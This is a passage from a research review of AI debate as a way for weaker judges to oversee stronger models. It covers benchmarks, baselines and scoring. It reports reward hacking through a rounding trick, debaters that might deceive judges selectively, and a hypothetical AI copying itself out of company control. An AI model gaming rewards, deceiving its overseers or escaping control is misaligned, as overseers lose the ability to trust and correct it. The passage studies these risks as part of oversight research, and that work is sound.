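| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
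| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. So when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped only a little or not at all. The single positive result is fairly weak evidence, since one comparison in 20 would reach that level of significance by chance and the experiment made many comparisons.

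On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B did better with the whole text than with a debate about it. Much of the judges' handicap was therefore the missing text. The experimenter could have removed that handicap by supplying the text, but has no comparable remedy for a judge that can't follow a proof.

The kind of task also affects whether debate works better with stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which suggested that debate would improve as models did. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They saw the same trend, though weaker, on tasks with a hidden article. On the other text-only tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. They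 suggest that a judge depends more on the debaters when only the debaters have the information. If so, part of the trend Khan and colleagues found may have come from more persuasive debaters choosing better quotations.

Debate may still be able to bridge a gap in ability, despite these results. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, and less on judging debates. A judge with some training in that task might have done better.

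### Other ways to make a judge weak

Elasky and colleagues draw the same distinction to explain why they chose programming problems and puzzles. Their judge can see the whole task and the proposed answer, so the experiment tests whether a critic helps it check that answer. Any weakness in the judge must therefore come from something other than missing information, and experimenters can create that weakness in several ways.

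One way to create a gap is to choose a smaller or older model as the judge. The gap in capability is then real, but it may be narrow. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems from the mathematics set it would be judging. The model in training started slightly below that and reached 73% to 77%, depending on the training method, so the judge ended up at most about ten points behind. A person overseeing a system that solves problems no person can solve would be much further behind, and might not recognise the methods it used.

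Another way to create a gap is to switch off the judge's private reasoning, which current models usually write out before they answer. Kenton and colleagues did this in some runs and also limited the judge's visible reply to fewer than fifty words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems independently. This method is convenient because it weakens a judge without changing the task or the model. The judge becomes something like an expert in a hurry, who knows the ideas but has no time to apply them. Parrish and colleagues' 90-second limit put people in much the same position. Human overseers of an advanced system might instead have plenty of time but not understand the ideas.

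The experimenter can also recruit people who lack the relevant expertise, as in the sandwiching trials. Their ignorance is real, and they read and respond to persuasion as other people do. But if the answer key comes from experts, the test can only cover things that some people already know. Human judges also remember what they have read, so Khan and colleagues could use each story only once per person, which left them 200 usable questions for all their human trials. A model judge can see the same question any number of times.

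A judge can also lack information that the debaters have while being more capable than they are. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), pairs of models debated questions about images before a judge that could read text but not see. The judge had both debaters' descriptions of the image, and debates took place only where the two disagreed. On those questions, the best of the four debaters had been right 55.0% of the time alone and the worst 30.7%. After debates, the average accuracy was between 58.6% and 60.5%, depending on which debater was involved. But the judge had 32 billion parameters and special training in reasoning, while each debater had about 7 billion, so this was not a case of a weak overseer supervising a strong system. Some of the improvement may have come from a more capable model working through two descriptions of a picture.

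### When a task becomes too easy

Without a hidden text, researchers need questions that are hard to answer and easy to mark. Mathematics problems with a single final answer, programming problems with a set of tests, and logic puzzles with one solution all fit well. But models improve at these tasks very quickly. A task is saturated once models score so high that a protocol has little left to improve.

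Saturation can affect the judge as well as the debaters. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, an early report from a project on training models through debate, used competition problems from the public MATH dataset. With a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the debate protocols did better than consultancy and worse than training on the true answers, as the researchers had expected. They then replaced the judge with Qwen3-30B, the same model as the debaters. This judge classified solutions almost perfectly before training began, which left little room for debate to improve its accuracy, and the protocols became hard to tell apart.

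The debater also scored close to the maximum on this dataset. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the project restricted the debater's private reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. For their own study, they used a private set of harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which they did not need to restrict the debater.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) list the datasets they had to drop. Their models had saturated two sets of logic puzzles, a programming test called HumanEval+ and the first version of ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out the rule behind a series of coloured grids. Three more datasets had too many wrong answers in the answer key, which lowers the score at which a dataset saturates. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect judge will score about 95%, and any remaining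 differences between protocols may reflect how well they reproduce the mistakes. The datasets they kept were a second, harder version of ARC-AGI, a set of programming contests and three collections of very difficult mathematics.

Other researchers could still use the first version of ARC-AGI that year. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* used it along with programming problems and formal proofs. To leave room for improvement, the group chose questions that its debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly less than 60% of the time. It also ran the debater without private reasoning, because each question needed over 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. So whether a task is saturated depends on the model, the questions, and how much reasoning the experimenter allows.

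To check this selection, Arcadia Alignment randomly drew 30 other questions from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved and sometimes failed in 50 attempts. Debate could not improve the result on a question the model always solved, and the judge would have no correct solution to recognise if the model never solved it. The general pattern of results held, though the benefit of a rebuttal on ARC-AGI was larger. Even with this selection, some protocols scored close enough to perfect to hide any further effect.

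Denying the debaters private reasoning had a side effect. A critic would announce several faults in a solution, find that each was not a fault after all, and only then reach a real one. By then the judge had good reason to doubt the critic. A model that could think first would probably have mentioned only the real fault. The strongest available debaters are the best stand-ins for a future system, but they are also the most likely to saturate the task, and weakening them to prevent this makes the experiment less representative of that system.

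A judge may also know the answer because the test material was in its training text, a problem called contamination. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had trained on them. This did no harm when GPT-4 was a debater, since debaters are given the story, but a model judge that remembers the story has no information gap. Khan and colleagues' test of the judge without any help is partly a check for this. The judge scored 48% with two answers to choose from, which suggests that it was guessing. But a judge might recognise the story only when a debater quotes from it. The check would miss this, and the experimenter would then credit the debate with something the judge had remembered.

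In mathematics, contamination can affect both the judge and the debaters. A judge that has seen the problem in training is stronger than it should be, and a debater that has seen it may give the right answer without being able to defend it. A private dataset makes this less likely, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment.

### Right answers from faulty steps

Even a fresh and difficult mathematics problem has a drawback as a test of debate, because the answer key usually covers only the final answer. Suppose a proposer simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 above and below the line, and gets 1/4. The critic correctly objects that one can't cancel digits like that, and the judge rejects the solution. But 16/64 does equal 1/4, so the verdict counts as wrong under the answer key, even though the critic was honest and the judge followed a sound argument.

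To get the verdict right, the judge would have to work out 16/64 for itself. Kenton and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their 2026 study, in which they told the judge and critic to go by the final answer alone. Once the critic has found a real fault, the judge can no longer rely on the proposer's answer and may need to derive the correct one independently. That is much harder than checking a single step, and debate was attractive for weak judges because it would only require the easier task. Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often this problem occurred.

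The effect of scoring verdicts against the final answer depends on how many faulty solutions end in the right answer. If 100 solutions each contain a real error and 30 of them still reach the correct answer, a judge that rejects every solution with a proven error will give 30 wrong verdicts, however good the critic is. A less careful judge that ignores the argument and recognises a plausible final number could score higher.

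There is evidence that training on final answers produces solutions of this kind. *The Weakest Link* (2026) compared several ways of training a model to solve mathematics problems, including a reward for correct final answers. A judge model then compared pairs of solutions from different methods, with instructions to look for logical gaps and false leaps even if the final answers were identical. The models trained only on the final-answer reward gave many correct answers, but their solutions won 25.5% of the comparisons on one set of problems and 30.9% on another. In one case, the model had learned an artificial rounding trick that gave the rewarded answer without a sound derivation.

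Those percentages are not error rates, because a solution can lose a comparison when the other one is clearer or more complete, and the judge was a model instructed to find fault. But the result does show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and it concerns the kind of reward that many developers use to make models better at mathematics. A debater trained with that reward may often reach the right answer through reasoning it can't defend.

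The difficulty is probably smaller when two debaters defend different answers, as in the QuALITY experiments, because a judge who finds a flaw in one argument can still compare it with the other side's case. With a proposer and a critic, the judge has only one answer to accept or reject. Some tasks also connect the argument more closely to the answer. A critic who names an input on which a program fails has refuted both the program and the explanation of it, and a single invalid step makes a formal proof fail. This is one reason for using code and formal proofs, although a machine can also do much of the checking in both.

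Researchers could instead score the judge on whether it spots faulty steps, but they would need a reliable record of which steps are faulty. Experts or another model would have to read every solution to produce that record, and if a model did it, someone would have to show that the model could be trusted.

### Work that has no answer key

The tasks that pass all these tests are rather far from the ones that motivate the research. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* aims to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research, such as interpreting a set of results or designing experiments to investigate a hypothesis. Its experiment used competition mathematics because it is easy to score. The researchers would have preferred to measure honesty, but found it harder to define precisely, and they asked readers to suggest better datasets.

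Kenton and colleagues name summaries of long documents, records of what a coding agent has done, open-ended research and conflicts between values as tasks where debate would be most useful. They also explain that mathematics is an odd substitute for these tasks, because a developer who had the correct answers could train on them directly and would not need a judge. In their debate runs they hid the answers from the training process and used them only to measure the results. This reproduces a developer's lack of an answer key, but not what else makes the tasks they named different, for instance that a research plan can be sensible in one respect and hopeless in another, or that two competent reviewers may disagree about it. If an experimenter used one reviewer's opinion as the ground truth, the judge's score would partly measure agreement with that reviewer.

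Elasky and colleagues say they are unsure whether their results will carry over to less clear-cut tasks, and they plan to study some of those next. Arcadia Alignment defends starting with checkable tasks, arguing that if debate training can't help there, "it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones".

This is a sensible way to save money, but the inference is less secure than it sounds. Khan and colleagues found that debate failed on exam questions with definite answers but worked on the interpretation of short stories. A capable judge can often work out a mathematical answer alone, so debate has less to contribute than on a question where the judge depends on others for the evidence. Success on mathematics wouldn't show that debate works on other tasks either. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one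 when no objective answer exists.

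## How can a protocol look better than it is?

Even on a suitable task, a protocol's score can be misleading. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which a strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the right one more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would have been right just as often, and would probably have beaten a weak judge who tried to weigh the arguments. Yet OpenTrust involves no oversight, because the judge would also accept false answers if the model started giving them.

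Something similar happened in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. The consultant's own answer was right on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with pictures. When the consultant defended that answer, the judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the consultant is right 84% of the time, and the judge agrees with it 90% of the time in either case. The judge is then right in 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 77%, of cases. That looks respectable, but the judge would have been right 84% of the time by always agreeing.

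### Beating a consultant who is often wrong

If a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. But the coin toss also makes consultancy easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a win for debate then shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Almost any protocol that presents both sides might pass that test, so passing it doesn't show which protocol is best. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledged that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

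A gullible judge makes the baseline weaker still. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". If sides are balanced, the consultant defends the right answer in 50 out of 100 consultancies. A judge that agrees with the consultant 90 times must therefore accept the wrong answer at least 40 times, so it can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the evidence. The model judge in that study scored 54%.

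Khan and colleagues' study shows how much this can distort a comparison. With debate, human and model judges both scored about 28 points higher than they did unaided. But people did much better with a consultant than the model did, so debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for the model. That lead alone would suggest that debate helped the model more than twice as much as it helped people.

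According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), consultancy can produce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. The paper also cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. If so, debate's lead over consultancy could grow as models improve, even if debate became no more useful.

Researchers can make the baseline harder to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had trained to persuade it, so the researchers first trained the judge to be less trusting. They also added double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's. Double consultancy closed most of debate's lead over a single consultant, so most of that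 lead seems to have come from the judge reading both sides, and less from the debaters' replies to each other.

The choice of baseline also matters with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate judges finished 10 points ahead of consultancy judges but had improved by only 7 points themselves. Carro and colleagues made a similar before-and-after comparison and also found that consultancy did not help judges. This design measures whether judges improved, but some of the improvement could come from the extra time and reading they had before their second verdict.

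### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong score for a method meant to make models truthful. They propose measuring how much better a model does by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood. They call the strong model the agent, and treat the judge's belief in its answer as its reward. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

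where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that one.

In the lighthouse example, suppose a consultant defends A, the true answer, and the judge ends up 80% sure of A. In a separate run, the consultant defends B, and the judge ends up 60% sure of B. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 (here, 1.4) because they come from different conversations. Within each conversation, the judge's probabilities for A and B still sum to 1.

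The judge sides with the consultant both times and is right only once, so judge accuracy would make this consultancy look useless. The agent score difference is positive because the consultant gains slightly more by defending the truth. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0. When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the agent, so the two probabilities do sum to one and the score becomes another measure of how strongly the judge believes the right answer.

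The same score works for a judge alone, because the agent can receive the probability the judge already gave the agent's answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say this allows a meaningful comparison even when the judge lacks information. The comparison covers the incentives, but it can't separate the value of the arguments from the value of the evidence they bring.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, each with a plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. They also tested a protocol called Propaganda, a simple stand-in for RLHF in which the judge reads one argument and can't ask questions. For the results, they used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. Zero still means that an agent scores as well by lying as by telling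 the truth, but the maximum is 2, so these numbers can't be compared with the 0.29 above.

| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but its average lead was about 1.06 over consultancy and only 0.15 over the judge alone. The 0.15 lead corresponds to a rise in the judge's average belief in the right answer from about 81% to 85%. This gain is modest and comes from 100 questions with one judge, and the researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative.

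Consultancy did far worse than Propaganda, although the judge heard only one side in both. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also explain part of the difference, by making consultants more likely to mislead. Consultants were told that neither their answer nor their arguments had to be correct. Propaganda agents received the debaters' instructions, which led them to expect an opponent and did not explicitly permit false arguments.

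The most serious limitation is that the models only acted out dishonesty. The experimenters knew the correct answer and told the agent which side to take. The results therefore apply to real deception only if a model playing a liar behaves enough like one that is trying to deceive its judge. A real deceiver could choose when to lie, and might lie only on the questions where the judge was easiest to fool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also warn that trends among current models may not hold for superhuman ones, and that a protocol may do well only on questions with known answers.

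They also want future work to examine the worst cases. An average can hide a rare disaster, such as one piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI system copy itself out of a company's control. A judge could resist deception on 99 questions and fail completely on the hundredth, and the protocol would still have a high average score.

### Should the consultant choose its side?

Another way to strengthen the baseline is to let the consultant choose its answer, as Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024). The consultant is trained to be as convincing as possible, and the overseer accepts whichever answer it chooses. If the truth is easier to defend, the consultant has to tell the truth to be as convincing as possible, even if it would otherwise deceive. In the earlier example, it would always choose A, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. If a coin toss picks the answer instead, the judge hears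 only one of the two cases and finds either convincing. To do better than chance, the judge would also need to know how convincing a correct answer normally sounds.

Open consultancy could even beat debate. In one of Roger's invented cases, the judge understands only Spanish, and the expert doesn't know this. A debate helps only when the decisive quotation happens to be in Spanish. But a consultant who can't predict which quotations the judge will understand does best by always defending the true answer, in case the judge understands the decisive one. Roger therefore wants debate researchers to check that their protocol improves on open consultancy.

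In the discussion below the post, a researcher who worked on the earlier experiments defended the coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which makes it hard to see whether one protocol informs the judge better than another. Starting from even odds makes such differences easier to detect. The researcher also thought the proper comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the model chooses its side too.

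Another reply questioned whether the truth is more convincing when a non-expert hears only one side. A model can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to reject one if it saw both. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AI, though it was an open question how soon and on which tasks. Roger also accepted consultancy with random sides as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For finding out how best to use an untrusted expert, it is more useful to compare debate with its strongest alternative.

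The coin toss also makes consultancy a fair test of robustness. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case and acknowledged that an ordinary model may be right more than half the time. In their consultancies between people, 52% of the judges' mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant could presumably do better. The situation is also common in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. For this purpose, the most useful number is how often the judge accepts a false answer, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

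Kenton and colleagues' results show why it is worth scoring judges separately on the strong model's right and wrong answers. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they did slightly worse in debate when the model had chosen correctly. A developer might accept that trade to avoid training a model on its own mistakes, even if overall accuracy did not improve.

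These results don't test Roger's proposal, however, because nobody had trained the consultant to choose the more convincing side. The researchers reused their earlier consultancies, keeping those in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given by itself. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work, Roger wrote that open consultancy is a way to extract a model's beliefs, and that its failure to catch the model's mistakes was no surprise. Roger wanted to know whether a consultant trained to persuade would still argue for what it believed.

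### A baseline can be weak by accident

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline because it has no critic and doesn't force the proposer to defend a solution it would otherwise reject. Accuracy can also mislead, because a judge that approves every solution scores 80% if 80 of 100 are correct.

They therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. For incorrect solutions, for example, the F1 score combines the share of them that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were right. The judge that approves everything gets 0.89 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

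Even with this baseline and score, the wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. Elasky and colleagues later removed these and two related instructions, then judged the same transcripts again. With Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the macro-F1 scores on programming problems were:

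| What the judge saw | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 0.661 | 0.746 |
| The same, plus the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| The full debate with a critic | 0.833 | 0.847 |

Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7, almost entirely because consultancy improved. Elasky and colleagues think the sceptical instructions led the judge to overrule correct solutions when it heard only one side, and they treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate. That lead was still statistically significant, but half of the original lead had depended on instructions that made consultancy perform worse.

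They also checked whether debate did better only because it used a second speaker. Adding another consultant that defended its own solution made no significant difference with the 35B judge and lowered the score with a smaller judge. This suggests that the critic contributed more than extra computation, at least on programming problems. They did not run this check on the logic puzzles.

### The comparisons a convincing result needs

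No single baseline can rule out all these explanations, so a convincing experiment would include several.

| Comparison | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| The judge alone, with the same time and information | The judge gained from extra evidence or extra thinking |
| The strong model's own answer, which the judge simply accepts | The judge only inherited the model's accuracy |
| A consultant who chooses its answer | One honest explanation would have helped as much |
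| A consultant who has to defend a false answer | The judge believes whatever it hears |
| Both sides' arguments, without replies | The debaters' replies added nothing |

The comparison with an unaided judge needs the most care, because both judges should have the same information. When the story is hidden from the judge, this means giving the unaided judge the debaters' quotations without their arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did. In Khan and colleagues' study, the unaided judge saw none of the story, so debate's 28-point gain over that judge includes the benefit of seeing the quotations.

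On a mathematics problem, the judge already has the same information as the debaters, but a model that reads a debate before answering still does more computation than one that answers immediately. The unaided judge should therefore be allowed a similar amount of reasoning. More reasoning does not always help, though. When Kenton and colleagues told their judges to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy usually fell or showed no significant change. A fair test would try several reasoning settings for the unaided judge and compare debate with the one that gives the best results.

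## How capable must the judge be before debate helps?

In theory, debate can work with a very weak judge, as long as the judge can settle the one small claim that the debaters narrow their dispute to.

### Checking one step in a million

Suppose Alice adds up 10,000 numbers and writes down every running total. Bob thinks her answer is wrong and points the judge to line 4,812, where Alice wrote that 41,317 + 26 is 41,353. The judge works out that line, gets 41,343, and Bob wins. If the line had been right, Alice would have won, even though the judge had checked nothing else.

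Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this cross-examination and calculate how much of the debate the judge has to read. They represent the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, this takes at most

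log₂(m) + 3

bits. A circuit with a million gates needs about 23 bits, and one a million times larger needs about 43. Most of those bits only spell out the number of the gate, so the judge makes a single check in both cases.

The same trick works on the judge's own procedure. If the judge would normally run a long calculation on the transcript, Alice can write out that calculation and Bob can look for an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the number of bits the judge reads need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, for essentially every problem that Irving and colleagues had shown debate could settle. The judge can't read much less than this, because a judge that reads k bits has at most about 2ᵏ places where it might look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must therefore be at least about log₂ n.

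These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never overlook an error. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more, according to Elasky and colleagues' summary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters were limited, or if the judge were a language model, since the debaters couldn't inspect its workings.

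*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) count human judgements directly, rather than bits of a transcript. Both represent the person as an oracle that answers any question put to it, and look for protocols that consult the oracle rarely. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the rest of the work is a plan in ordinary language. The plan might be instructions for reviewing a research paper, with the person answering only questions such as whether a certain table supports a certain claim.

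This framework treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so it does not represent a judge who gets a small question wrong. Real judges make such mistakes. If a judge gets 99 steps in 100 right, a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weakness can steer every dispute to the step the judge gets wrong. The judge can therefore be very limited, but it has to be reliable on any step that a debater can reach. Most people could check Alice's addition, but fewer could check whether a program fails on a given input.

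### Five debaters and their judges

The proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran are fairly close to cross-examination, because the critic can point to a fault in a written solution and the judge can check whether the fault is real. Unlike Bob, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both could win if the solution was right.

The experiments used five pairs of models. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems, and two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the ARC-AGI coloured-grid test. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

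| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
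| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gains are in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. The error rates of the larger Qwen pair, scaled to 1,000 programs, show what a gain of 14 points means in practice:

| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs rejected (of 263) | 103 | 176 |
| Right programs approved (of 737) | 702 | 703 |
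| F1 on wrong programs | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| F1 on right programs | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Nearly all the benefit came from catching wrong programs that the judge would otherwise have approved. The judge's ordinary accuracy rose by only about 7 points, because most of the programs were right. Macro-F1 gives the wrong ones more weight than accuracy does, which makes sense if the verdicts will be used as training rewards, because a model rewarded for faulty solutions learns to produce more of them.

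The puzzle results followed the same pattern. Wrong answers that the judge approved fell from 18.3% of all cases to 8.3% with the Gemini pair, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with the Claude pair. For the two pairs that showed no gain, the experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 to 5 points or more, so debate may have helped them slightly.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

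Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that gained and those that didn't. One was how much better the critic was at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that saw the solution but no arguments. Going by their error counts, the critic scored roughly 12 to 20 points of macro-F1 higher than the judge in the three pairs that gained. In the smaller Qwen pair it scored less than a point higher, and the gpt-oss critic did worse than its judge.

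Debate helped only when the critic was better at checking solutions than the judge already was. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairs where debate failed, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

The judges also differed in what they did with an objection. Claude Opus read samples of their correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program or working out the rule behind a puzzle. The table gives the share that included a check.

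| Judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two lowest-ranked judges could check solutions and usually did when there was no critic. When a critic took part, they checked much less and tended to summarise what the participants had said. Nobody compared the reviewer's labels with a human reader's. Each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points, which is too small to explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

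It is less clear that the lack of checking caused the failures. In both pairs that failed, the critic was also no better than the judge, which alone could explain the result. Even a judge that checks carefully can't learn much from a critic that knows no more than it does. Separating the two explanations would require a judge that doesn't check and a critic that is clearly better than the judge, and none of the five pairs has that combination.

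It is also somewhat unclear what the successful judges contributed. Their scores after reading the critic were within 3 points of the critic's own, and a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have matched its score exactly. The high checking rates suggest that these judges did more than copy, but on average a developer would have got nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The judge would be more useful if the critic were trying to mislead it, but these critics were not trained to do so, and their instructions described the exercise as collaborative.

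### Two programs and what the judges made of them

In one problem from the published transcripts, the program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points that grows from a root. Each point's score is the number of points in its branch, including itself, and the scores must add up to a given total s. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, when two points hang directly from the root. A chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For n = 3 and s = 3, the program should therefore answer that no such tree exists. But it rejected only totals smaller than n, so it printed a tree with a total of 5.

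Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge went through the problem's examples, found nothing wrong and approved the program. After the debate, it made the kind of small, decisive check that the theory relies on. It chose n = 3 and s = 3 itself, traced the program step by step, confirmed that the total was impossible and rejected the program.

In their summary of the case, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with the argument about the smallest total, but their full transcript shows that the critic told the judge the program was correct. While preparing its speech, the critic had worked out the true minimum, 2n − 1, and noted that the program might be wrong. It then recalled an instruction to present its position as correct whatever happened, and kept defending the program. Some of its doubt seems to have reached the proposer, whose next speech dismissed n = 2 and s = 2 as an extreme edge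 case. The judge marked both debaters wrong.

The published success on a puzzle is similar. The Claude critic noted that the proposed grid contained a second copy of the input, but concluded that this might be allowed and endorsed the grid. The judge returned to the point, found that none of the five worked examples had two copies, and rejected the answer. In both cases, a capable judge followed up a doubt that the critic had dropped. A judge unable to do this would have seen two participants agreeing on a wrong answer.

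The example of failure comes from the gpt-oss pair, and its summary contradicts the full transcript. The task is to find the fewest grid points that must be blocked so that no path leads out of a circle of radius n. In the transcript, the program contains a line that handles n = 0. The critic attacked a different program, one that printed 4n, and the judge correctly said so. According to the summary, the program gave the wrong answer for n = 0, the critic pointed this out, and the judge dismissed the bug by inventing the line that handles it.

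The solution was still wrong and failed the hidden tests. For n = 4 it prints 16, but the answer is 20, because 20 points inside the circle each have a separate neighbour outside, and at least one point of each pair must be blocked. Neither the critic nor the judge tried n = 4. The judge did try n = 10, but it listed the program's output, 64, as the expected answer, although 56 blocked points are enough. It had taken its expected answers from the proposer's formula, so its checks could not have exposed an error in that formula. This is a worse failure of checking than the one in the summary, but the critic had given the judge nothing true to work with.

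A judge's willingness to check isn't enough either. In a third case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a made-up bug in which the program overwrote the wrong item in a list. The line just above the supposed bug prevents this.

### When the judge catches up with the critic

A judge can also be too capable for debate to add much. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and had it judge the same transcripts. Simplifying the judge's instructions had already cut debate's lead over consultancy in half, and the stronger judge cut it further.

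| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The score after debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four cases. Debate's lead shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose.

The simpler instructions had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, lowering its scores by 2 to 7 points. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because the share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. Debate gave this judge no significant gain with either wording, so the split between the pairs remained, but the size of a gain depends on the wording of the judge's task. The experimenters did not repeat the test on the puzzles or with the smallest judge.

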